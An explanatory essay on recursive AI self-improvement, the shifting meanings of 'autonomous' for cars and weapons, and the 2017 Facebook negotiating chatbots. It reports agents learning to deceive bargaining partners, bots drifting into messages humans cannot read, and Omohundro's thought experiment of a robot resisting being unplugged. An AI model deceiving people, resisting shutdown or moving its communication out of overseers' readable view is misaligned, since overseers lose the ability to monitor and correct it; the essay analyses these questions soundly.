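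The search that produced NASNet did not improve itself, because a NASNet network could label a photograph but could not propose a network. Zoph and Le's search might have, because it had also found a new component for language-processing networks that beat the LSTM, the standard component of the time. Their controller was itself built from LSTMs, so they could have rebuilt it with the new component. They did not report trying, and a year later the NASNet controller was still an LSTM. Rebuilding it would probably have helped little, because nearly all the computing went into training the candidates, and a search method that only modestly beat random choice had little room to speed that up.

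### Good's argument and Hawking's remark

The idea that such a loop might close is much older than deep learning. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set it out in a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
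2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

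The first three steps are hard to dispute once someone has built the machine. The fourth needs more support, because improvements may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. If the first round of redesign adds 10 points to some measure of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points. If each later round instead adds 1.2 times as much, ten rounds add about 260 points and the gains keep growing. Whether an explosion follows depends on which of these patterns holds, though Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would.

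The physicist Stephen Hawking brought a version of the argument to a mass audience on 2 December 2014, in a television interview with the BBC's Rory Cellan-Jones. Mark Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, quotes the reply. Once people had developed AI, Hawking said, it would "take off on its own", redesigning itself faster and faster. Spelled out, the remark contains five premises:

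1. People will develop full artificial intelligence, a machine that can match them.
2. Such a machine will be able to redesign itself.
3. It will do so without people.
4. Each redesign will come faster than the last.
5. People cannot keep up, because biological evolution is slow.

Hawking concluded that AI would supersede people. His third premise goes beyond Good's argument, since being able to redesign itself does not give an AI the chips, electricity or permission to do so. Hawking's fourth premise needs the same evidence as Good's last step. The fifth is the weakest, because people normally improve their machines through science and engineering, which they can speed up with AI, rather than by evolving.

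Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, University of London, rejected the first premise. He argued that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight, so a person working with an AI will always outdo the AI alone. But Good's argument doesn't depend on consciousness, only on a machine that designs well. A lack of insight would matter, but AI progress in mathematics and programming since Bishop wrote counts against that claim. He was more persuasive in arguing that a machine that cannot set its own goals has no reason to subjugate anyone. He worried more about crude automatic weapons.

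Hawking's remark made headlines that week, whatever its effect on public opinion. Reporters were using much the same words for existing machines as Good and Hawking had used for one that nobody had built. Bishop's chapter contains both uses, quoting Hawking and, a few pages later, the *New York Times* report of Google's cat network learning "on its own".

| Words | In a report on training | In Good's or Hawking's argument |
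|---|---|---|
| "On its own" | Without labels on the examples | Without people |
| "Improves itself" | A fixed rule adjusts the parameters | The machine changes its own design |
| "Builds AI" | A program picks the layout of an image classifier | A machine designs a better designer |
| "Superhuman" | Better than people at one game | Better than people at every intellectual task |

Reporters could write this way without having read Good, since the *Times* had already used "Teaches Itself" in a 1958 headline about the perceptron. But the overlap in wording let readers take AlphaZero's four hours of chess training as the first stage of Hawking's take-off, although none of Hawking's premises describes what AlphaZero did in that time.

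### AI research by AI in 2026

Self-improvement requires a product that can do its designer's job, and in 2017 none existed. As of late 2026, AI models write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. The new models they help train can take over their work and often do it better.

The best public evidence on the size of the effect comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and examined the AI company Anthropic from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up.

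Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

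The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions on 10 November because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and concluded that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times faster, which is consistent with 2^0.8. Even with its most aggressive settings, their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that by November 2026.

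All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI. Most of their simpler methods extend a recent trend and give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. The post's subtitle reuses Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for systems that do design work.

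Ten days later METR published a broader test of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, judged by how long the task takes people. In METR's original chart the horizon doubled every four months. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

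The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter because the forecast relies heavily on "research taste", the ability to choose promising work. In the median run of the forecasters' model, AI had already matched a typical researcher's taste by September. The staff's verdict on the test designs suggests that this estimate was too high, at least for one kind of research and for the models the public can use.

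Other critics question whether the tests resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that errors in the human timings could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly changed the doubling time. That error is far too small to explain the gap Naam found, which more likely reflects how much messier real projects are than test tasks.

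Reporters no longer exaggerate when they write that AI builds AI. The term "recursive self-improvement" now applies in part, because models help make successors that do more of the same work. METR's findings suggest that the effect is already large at one company. People are still involved, and most importantly, they still choose much of what to try.

Whether the loop will speed up by itself is still in dispute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks it into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thought METR's findings had greatly strengthened the case for the first link and somewhat strengthened the third. He was most worried about the second, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and extra labour may stop helping when that runs short. A doubling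 of speed had not yet run into that limit, but he still considered an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

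## "Autonomous"

The word "autonomous" has two meanings, which makes it easy to miss Bishop's best point against Hawking, about machines that cannot set their own goals. A system with operational autonomy carries out a task without human intervention, but people set its goal. A system with goal autonomy chooses its own goals. A car that drives its owner to the station unaided has operational autonomy. It would have goal autonomy if it decided for itself where to go.

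Engineers in the 2010s nearly always meant operational autonomy. In ordinary speech, however, an autonomous person or region is one that governs itself, and readers who bring that sense to a news story can slide between the meanings:

1. This car is autonomous.
2. Anything autonomous governs itself.
3. Anything that governs itself has aims of its own.
4. So this car has aims of its own, which may conflict with ours.

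Line 1 is true of some cars if "autonomous" means driving unaided, and line 2 is true if the word means self-governing, but no single meaning makes both lines true of any car in the news.

Some cases fall between the two kinds of autonomy. When people set a goal and leave the system to work out the steps, some of those steps are themselves small goals. A car that has to reach an exit may first need to get into the right-hand lane. The broader the task, the more of these choices the system makes, and the harder it is to foresee them all.

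### Johnson and Verdicchio's objection

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, worked out what engineers could sensibly mean by "autonomous." They imagined two programs that buy shares in the best company on the market, using criteria in their code. When two companies tie, one program asks its user to choose, while the other settles the tie itself, perhaps by alphabetical order or a random number, and so seems more autonomous. But nobody would call a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers autonomous, even though it needs no help either. Its programmer fixed every step in advance, whereas the share-buying programs act on data that arrives while they run.

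Johnson and Verdicchio therefore treated autonomy as a matter of degree. The more a machine determines what it does while running, in response to its surroundings and without human intervention, the more autonomous it is. Autonomy in this sense does not require the machine to have desires. A garden sprinkler with a moisture sensor, for example, is more autonomous than one on a timer.

Johnson and Verdicchio argued that the public instead takes "autonomous" to describe "an entity that has freewill and interests of its own", and infers that programming cannot control such an entity. They based this claim on the ordinary meaning of the word and offered no survey to support it.

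They also objected to what they called sociotechnical blindness, the habit of leaving out the people who make and run a system. A military drone programmed to select targets still depends on people who decide when to launch it, what instructions to give it and when to call it back. They proposed reserving the term "AI system" for the whole arrangement of program, people and institutions, so that readers could trace what "the system" did to someone's decision.

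Johnson and Verdicchio applied this to a famous thought experiment by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills the person trying to unplug it because nothing in its goal counts against murder. They replied that someone would first have to give the robot a weapon or an arm and the software to control it. They concluded that public fear was "misdirected" and should focus on the people who build and release such machines. Their companion paper, *AI Anxiety*, called many of the warnings from well-known figures "alarmist and unrealistic".

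### Why correcting the word leaves the risk

A system can do serious harm with operational autonomy alone. The argument uses little that Johnson and Verdicchio would reject:

1. A system with operational autonomy acts on circumstances that nobody is watching.
2. Its designers cannot foresee all of those circumstances.
3. So it will sometimes do things that nobody expected.
4. If it controls something dangerous, some of those things will cause serious harm.

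Johnson and Verdicchio accepted the first three steps and wrote that a machine's autonomy is linked to its unpredictability. They did not accept the fourth because designers limit what a machine can do. A robot vacuum cleaner may take an unexpected path, but it will not fly. They cited Microsoft's 2016 Twitter chatbot, which learned racial slurs from users but could not get into anyone's bank account.

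Software that can take only one kind of action can still do great damage, however. In August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital installed faulty trading software that could only place orders. The software did not use machine learning and had no interests of its own, but it placed millions of orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than 400 million dollars.

Johnson and Verdicchio's answer to another example has the same gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping and injures a child. Johnson and Verdicchio answered that the designers should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. This is a good argument about who is responsible, but the child is injured whoever is at fault, and most accidents involve something the designers should have thought of.

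Omohundro's argument does not depend on free will either. He supposes a machine that picks the actions that best serve a fixed goal, and notes that a machine cannot play chess after someone unplugs it. To be dangerous, the machine would have to work out the consequences of being unplugged and be able to prevent it. The chess programs of 2017 met neither condition, so Johnson and Verdicchio were right about the machines of their day. They went too far in calling such machines "impossible with the kind of computing available today and for the foreseeable future". They held that a robot can act only on commands already in its software, whether a programmer or machine learning put them there. In 2026, AI agents write new commands as they work and run them on computers connected to the internet. People still set the task, but nobody can list beforehand everything the agent might do to complete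 it.

### Cars

SAE International, an engineering association that sets standards for the car industry, published a scale of driving automation in January 2014. The US government adopted it in 2016.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do | Example from the 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drive | Most cars on the road |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and watch the road | Adaptive cruise control |
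| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly and step in without a prompt | Tesla's Autopilot |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions | Take over when the car asks | A traffic-jam system that Audi announced in 2017 but never enabled for customers |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, in those conditions | Waymo's driverless minivans in Arizona |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing | None |

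The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person is still the driver, even if the car is steering. Later editions of the standard advise engineers against the word "autonomous" on the grounds that even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands, so they do not govern themselves.

Headlines rarely made such distinctions. In October 2010 the *New York Times* published Markoff's report on Google's test fleet under the headline "Google Cars Drive Themselves, in Traffic". Markoff made clear that someone sat at the wheel, ready to take over. The cars had covered 1,000 miles without human intervention and more than 140,000 with occasional human control, so the headline accurately described less than one per cent of the driving.

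Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. It kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, and Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A year later Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for "full self-driving", although it had no software capable of it. Tesla sold a Level 2 product under the name Full Self-Driving for years, and added the word "Supervised" only in 2024.

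In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, drove under a lorry crossing the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in all. The board blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too heavily on the automation. It also faulted Tesla's design, which let drivers disengage from driving for long periods and use Autopilot on roads it was not built for.

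Brown knew the system well and had posted videos of it, so loose press wording is an unlikely cause. There is better evidence that names matter. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed roughly 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving only their names. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or less for each of the other names. With cars, the exaggerated language encouraged too much trust, whereas Johnson and Verdicchio were worried about fear.

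The Uber crash in Tempe in March 2018 involved a more ambitious system, meant eventually to drive without a human operator, though one sat at the wheel during testing. The car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before it hit her. According to the safety board, the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. To avoid sudden braking at false alarms, they had also kept the computer from making emergency stops and relied on the operator to brake, but she had been watching a television show on her phone.

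Both sides of the argument over the word "autonomous" can use this case. Johnson and Verdicchio could point out that people had made every decision that mattered, including which pedestrians the system should expect and whether to disable the braking. But nobody at Uber had decided that the car should hit someone, and understanding the word correctly would not have prevented the crash.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

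Definitions matter more for weapons because a treaty covers only the weapons that fit its definition. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reported the first American definition in November 2012, when the Pentagon issued it in Directive 3000.09. The directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, could "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this definition depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The directive also distinguishes human-supervised weapons, which an operator can monitor and halt, from semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

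Britain's Ministry of Defence set a much higher standard. In its 2011 doctrine, which it kept in substance in 2017, an autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing its own course of action without depending on human oversight. The 2011 version also required it to understand a situation as well as a person could. The ministry called anything that followed preset rules "automated". Its definition still fell short of goal autonomy, since the machine would carry out someone else's intent, but no army had a system that came close to meeting the ministry's standard.

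In 2018, China gave the Geneva talks an even narrower description of autonomous weapons. The choice of definition mattered a great deal for existing weapons such as Phalanx and Harpy. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships since 1980, fires on incoming missiles by itself in automatic mode, though the crew can stop it. Harpy, an Israeli drone, flies over an area, searches for radar transmissions and dives into the source.

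| | United States, 2012 | Britain, 2011 and 2017 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an autonomous weapon does | Selects and engages targets after activation with no further human input | Understands higher-level intent and chooses how to achieve it | Kills, runs without human control throughout, cannot be stopped, strikes indiscriminately and learns beyond human expectations |
| Phalanx | Autonomous, with human supervision | Automated | Not autonomous, because the crew can stop it |
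| Harpy | Autonomous | Automated | Not autonomous, because it does not learn |

A government that defined autonomy this strictly could oppose autonomous weapons without giving up any weapons it owned. British ministers regularly said that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them.

In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence criticised the British definition in its report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, calling it "clearly out of step with the definitions used by most other governments". The committee thought this limited Britain's part in the international debate and hampered attempts to agree on a definition. It asked the government to bring in military and AI experts and adopt wording in line with other countries' within eight months. The Ministry of Defence replied that it had no plans to change the definition. In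 2023 another Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, found that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon and urged it to adopt one.

### "Killer robots" and *Slaughterbots*

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* two days before the Pentagon signed its directive. In April 2013 it and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaigners used "fully autonomous weapons" much as the Pentagon did, to mean machines that choose and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The slogan "killer robots" suggested more than that, and newspapers often illustrated their stories with pictures from the *Terminator* films, whose machines turn on humanity. The slogan was still in use in 2026, when Euronews put it in quotation marks in the headline *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference*.

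The film *Slaughterbots* was closer to the real argument. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, made it with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and released it in November 2017, as government experts met in Geneva. In the film, which lasts about eight minutes, a company boss demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. The drones never rebel or choose a cause, and they are dangerous only because they obey their users. The film therefore depicts operational autonomy without goal autonomy. Johnson and Verdicchio had already said that an open letter against such weapons made more sense than fears of uncontrollable AI.

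In the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had led the drafting of the 2012 directive, objected to the film's forecast. He argued that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones for killing civilians, that defences as simple as netting would work against them, and that a treaty would not stop terrorists. Russell and three colleagues replied that the components already existed and that their concern was mass production, which would let a few people kill on a scale that used to take an army. The two sides disagreed about cost, defences and supply, and neither side's case depended on what the drones might want.

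### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks became formal in 2017, with a Group of Governmental Experts. The group works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles without agreeing on what they applied to, and the Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that governments still had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons.

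The differences slowed the talks. The group repeatedly returned to the characteristics of the weapons under discussion, and states could seem to agree on a ban while meaning different machines. A ban based on China's description would have covered almost nothing that an army would want to build, while one based on the American description could have covered Phalanx and similar defences, which dozens of countries had.

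But a shared definition would probably not have produced a treaty. The United States had one of the broadest definitions and still opposed a ban. In a 2018 paper to the group, it argued that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Supporters of a treaty doubted that such weapons could reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and asked who would be responsible for mistakes.

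The most recent attempt to open treaty negotiations ended on 21 November 2026. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, kept the convention's 128 member states from starting them. The experts received two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The main dispute was whether existing laws of war are enough. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that current law already covers the weapons. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate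 and repeated its call for "meaningful human control".

### The American directive in 2026

The Pentagon's directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not human control in the sense many reporters have assumed. The Congressional Research Service explains that this can mean a person deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. The service also notes that, contrary to "a number of news reports", the United States does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reported that when the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It does require testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the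 Pentagon has to test it again.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning that a hurried revision could endanger American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). He also asked what safeguards there would be if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. That month the Senate's armed services committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

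The argument over definitions has moved from the weapon to the software behind it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that programs which merge sensor data, assign targets and decide when to strike should themselves count as autonomous weapons if they do so without a person. The House armed services committee's draft bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This is sensible, since a person who approves a list of targets drawn up by software may add very little judgment.

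Specialists still use "autonomous" inconsistently. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing terms when officials could not agree on what they meant. The CSIS paper states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy in a drone, then warns that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". It also reports that a typical strike in Ukraine with one small piloted drone takes three to six people.

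"Autonomous" has also become part of an institution's name. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reported that Hegseth proposed a new top-level military command in September, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the deadlines that followed two months later. Readers cannot tell from the name alone how much the command's machines will do without a person.

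### Three questions for any report

A reader who meets the word "autonomous" can replace it with three questions:

1. Who set the goal? If a person did, the system has operational autonomy, however impressive it is.
2. Who can stop it, and would they notice in time? An operator who is looking at a phone, or who has two seconds to react, is a weak safeguard.
3. What may it do unasked? The answer should list actions, such as steering, firing or spending money, and the conditions in which the system may take them.

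For the machines described above, the answers are as follows.

| | Who set the goal? | Who could stop it? | What could it do unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with Autopilot, 2016 | The driver | The driver, if watching the road | Steer, accelerate and brake |
| Uber's test car, 2018 | Uber | The operator, if watching the road | Drive a route, but not make an emergency stop |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The navy that uses it | The crew, within seconds | Fire on anything that fits its criteria for an incoming threat |
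| Harpy | The force that launches it | The crew, before launch | Search an area and destroy a radar |

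## The chatbots said to have invented their own language

Some of the most alarming AI headlines of the 2010s were about machines less capable than any in the table above. In 2017, researchers at Facebook built chatbots that exchanged short messages and then proposed how to divide a few books, hats and balls. The researchers set the goal and could stop the program at any time.

Reporters still applied all the earlier descriptions to these bots. An Atlantic article, republished by Nextgov as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), described the bots as "left to their own devices". Fast Company's design site described software that had "learned, and evolved", as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017). TechSpot claimed the system "decided English was too slow and inefficient" (Thubron, in *Facebook shuts down AI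 system after it invents own language*), which would mean it set its own goals.

### The experiment

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) set out to build software that could bargain with people in ordinary English. To collect examples, they paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, 15 cents a conversation to bargain in pairs over five to seven books, hats and balls. Each worker had private point values for the items, and the whole set was worth 10 points. The values overlapped, so the two workers could not both get all 10, and a pair that reached no deal scored nothing. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations.

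The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the workers by predicting each word they had written and how they had split the items. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they added a stage of reinforcement learning in which the network bargained with a second model and was rewarded according to the points it scored.

Suppose the network's average score so far is 5. If a conversation ends in a deal worth 8 points, the updating rule makes every word the network wrote in that conversation more likely. If the deal is worth 2, the rule makes those words less likely. The rule gives more weight to later words, and a word ten places before the end counts about 60 per cent as much as the last one.

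This calculation does not depend on whether the words are English. The network starts out using English because it was first trained to imitate people, but a strange phrase that happens to precede a good deal also becomes more likely. If the partner is learning too, it can adjust to the phrase, and the pair can drift further from English with every round. Lewis and colleagues found that updating both models "led to divergence from human language".

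As a precaution, the researchers kept the second model fixed, so the learner could win points only with messages that worked on a partner trained on the workers' English. After every four reinforcement updates, they also made one supervised update, which pulled the learner back towards the workers' wording.

They also tried a look-ahead method called rollouts. Before each turn the program drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best expected score. The models then bargained with new workers. The researchers had told these workers that the other side was human, and few seemed to realise otherwise.

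| Model | Its average score | The person's average score | Deals agreed | Its average score when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| With look-ahead | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The model with both methods was the only one to outscore the people it faced. Facebook wrote in its announcement that its best agent's performance "matched that of human negotiators" and that the agent "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome", but more than two in five of the agent's conversations with people ended without a deal. It averaged slightly fewer points than the model that only imitated people, and it outscored its partners because they did worse than that model's partners.

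Lewis and colleagues explained that people often preferred to get nothing rather than give in to a partner that kept repeating the same demand. The simulated partner, an imitation model, gave in more readily, and the same bargainer reached a deal with it 94.4 per cent of the time.

### From Facebook's post to the tabloids

The researchers mentioned the drift away from English only in passing and never called it a language. Facebook did call it one in a post of 14 June 2017, explaining that the second model was kept fixed because the agents had otherwise "developed their own language for negotiating".

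In *Language at the Limits of the Human*, an anthropologist's study of the episode as a moral panic, Handman (2023) follows the story from there to a Twitter user who picked out the remark and concluded that AI had found "better options than English". The tweet did not go viral, but it seems to have prompted a short article in the Atlantic, which Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) quoted on 16 June. On 20 June the Atlantic printed a sample of the drifted conversation. One bot, labelled Bob, wrote lines like "i can i i everything else", and the other, Alice, answered "balls have zero to me" followed by a long run of "to me".

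The transcript caused little alarm for almost six weeks. Fast Company brought it to a wider audience on 14 July with an article headlined "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" The article quoted two of the researchers, Mike Lewis and Dhruv Batra, and explained that Facebook had returned its chatbots to plain English.

The coverage became more alarming at the end of July. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM traced the country's coverage through the news agency IANS to a Tech Times story of 30 July, and then to an Inquisitr story of 29 July, which had reused Fast Company's transcript. Tech Times claimed in its headline that Facebook had shut the system down "before It Evolves into Skynet", the AI in the *Terminator* films. The technology site BGR ran the headline "Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug on AI after Bots Develop Their Own Language". The Sun asked,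 "Are machines taking over?"

Each retelling moved further from the experiment. IANS placed the incident just after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg's late-July quarrel over the dangers of AI, although Facebook had described it six weeks earlier. Kevin Warwick, a British robotics professor, told the Sun that such bots "could be lethal" if they were military ones. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking* repeated the remark, although the software in the experiment could only divide up items such as hats.

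### What Facebook "shut down"

Batra replied on 31 July. He called the coverage "clickbaity", according to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), and wrote that changing the parameters of an experiment was not the same as shutting down AI. Lewis told Snopes, the fact-checking site, that in some early experiments the bots earned rewards only for achieving their goal, and that after thousands of conversations they were using words in ways people would not. "So we stopped those experiments," he said, adding that the team changed the training and the project continued.

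In their paper, Lewis and colleagues describe a training method they chose because an earlier one had led the bots away from English, and they mention no shutdown or alarm. But Gizmodo, in an article correcting the panic, accepted that Facebook "did indeed shut down the conversation". Mark Wilson, who wrote the Fast Company article, told BOOM that the bots were reprogrammed, which probably meant shutting them down for a moment. The invented part of the story was that the researchers had acted out of fear. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) kept its headline but amended the text to explain that the researchers had not been afraid of the results.

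Some other versions of the story described the method incorrectly. TheWrap's *Facebook Project's Artificial Intelligence Rivals Human Dealmakers* reported that the researchers "had to pause the experiment", perhaps because Facebook's post described a model as "fixed". Fast Company called the set-up a "generative adversarial network", a different technique in which one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. Gizmodo repeated the error in its correction.

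The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*, published on 1 August, gave a more reassuring explanation, that "a software bug was found and fixed". Fast Company had similarly written of a programming mistake. The paper mentions no bug, and the word is misleading. A program with a bug doesn't do what its code was meant to do, whereas this program raised exactly the score the researchers had told it to raise, and they had left English out of that score. Calling the problem a bug implies that fixing it settled the matter, but anyone who trains a system on a reward can leave something out of it.

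### Whether it was a language

The word "secret" was wrong, because the researchers had the full text. "Language" is harder to judge. Batra explained the repetition as a shorthand in which saying a word five times could mean wanting five copies of an item. Reporters interpreted the repetition in incompatible ways. In 2017, Quartz suggested that "iii" might stand for "want" or "orange". Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, read "i i can i i i everything else" as a claim to three items, with the rest going to the other side.

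The main evidence that the messages carried meaning is that such conversations sometimes ended in a deal, as a Facebook spokesperson told the Atlantic. But a pair of bots could also reach deals by settling into a fixed habit, whatever the messages were. Scrambling the messages and seeing whether the deals got worse would be a simple check, but the paper doesn't report one.

The Atlantic consulted the linguist Mark Liberman, who published his full answers in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017). He did not object to the word "language", since people also speak of "machine language", but he doubted that the bots' messages had the structure of a human language. He called the episode "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident" and bet that nothing descended from it would exist in ten years.

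Researchers elsewhere were producing such codes on purpose. In March 2017, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel of OpenAI published work on simulated agents that developed a simple language to coordinate their tasks. Lewis and colleagues cited this work in their paper.

### What the corrections lost

The corrections were right that nobody had lost control of anything, but several also treated the drift as having no wider interest. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student working at OpenAI, told The Register that it was "a very general phenomenon" and "nothing to be concerned about". His reassurance was fair about bots trading hats. But the drift is of wider interest because it is general. The same thing will happen elsewhere, since nothing in training preserves English if the reward does not require it.

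People who supervise AI systems by reading their messages need those messages to stay readable. One of the Facebook researchers had made this point to Fast Company before the panic, saying that people already could not see how complex AIs reached their results and that conversations between AIs would make this worse.

Many corrections also left out the deception. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "*learnt to deceive* without any explicit human design" (their italics). In their account, pursuing a good score was enough to produce it. In one of their examples, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the model, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. The model first asked for the hats and the books. When the person refused, it settled for the hats and let the person have the rest, scoring 10 points to the person's 6.

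The example does not establish deception, because a bargainer that opened by asking for nearly everything, with no attempt to mislead, would have written the same message. Lewis and colleagues reported "numerous cases" but gave no count, and they did not test whether the model represented what its partner believed. They did have a reason to expect deception. The workers had generally been honest, so the imitation model would rate a deceptive message as unlikely, but such a message could still earn a high score, and choosing messages by score would favour it.

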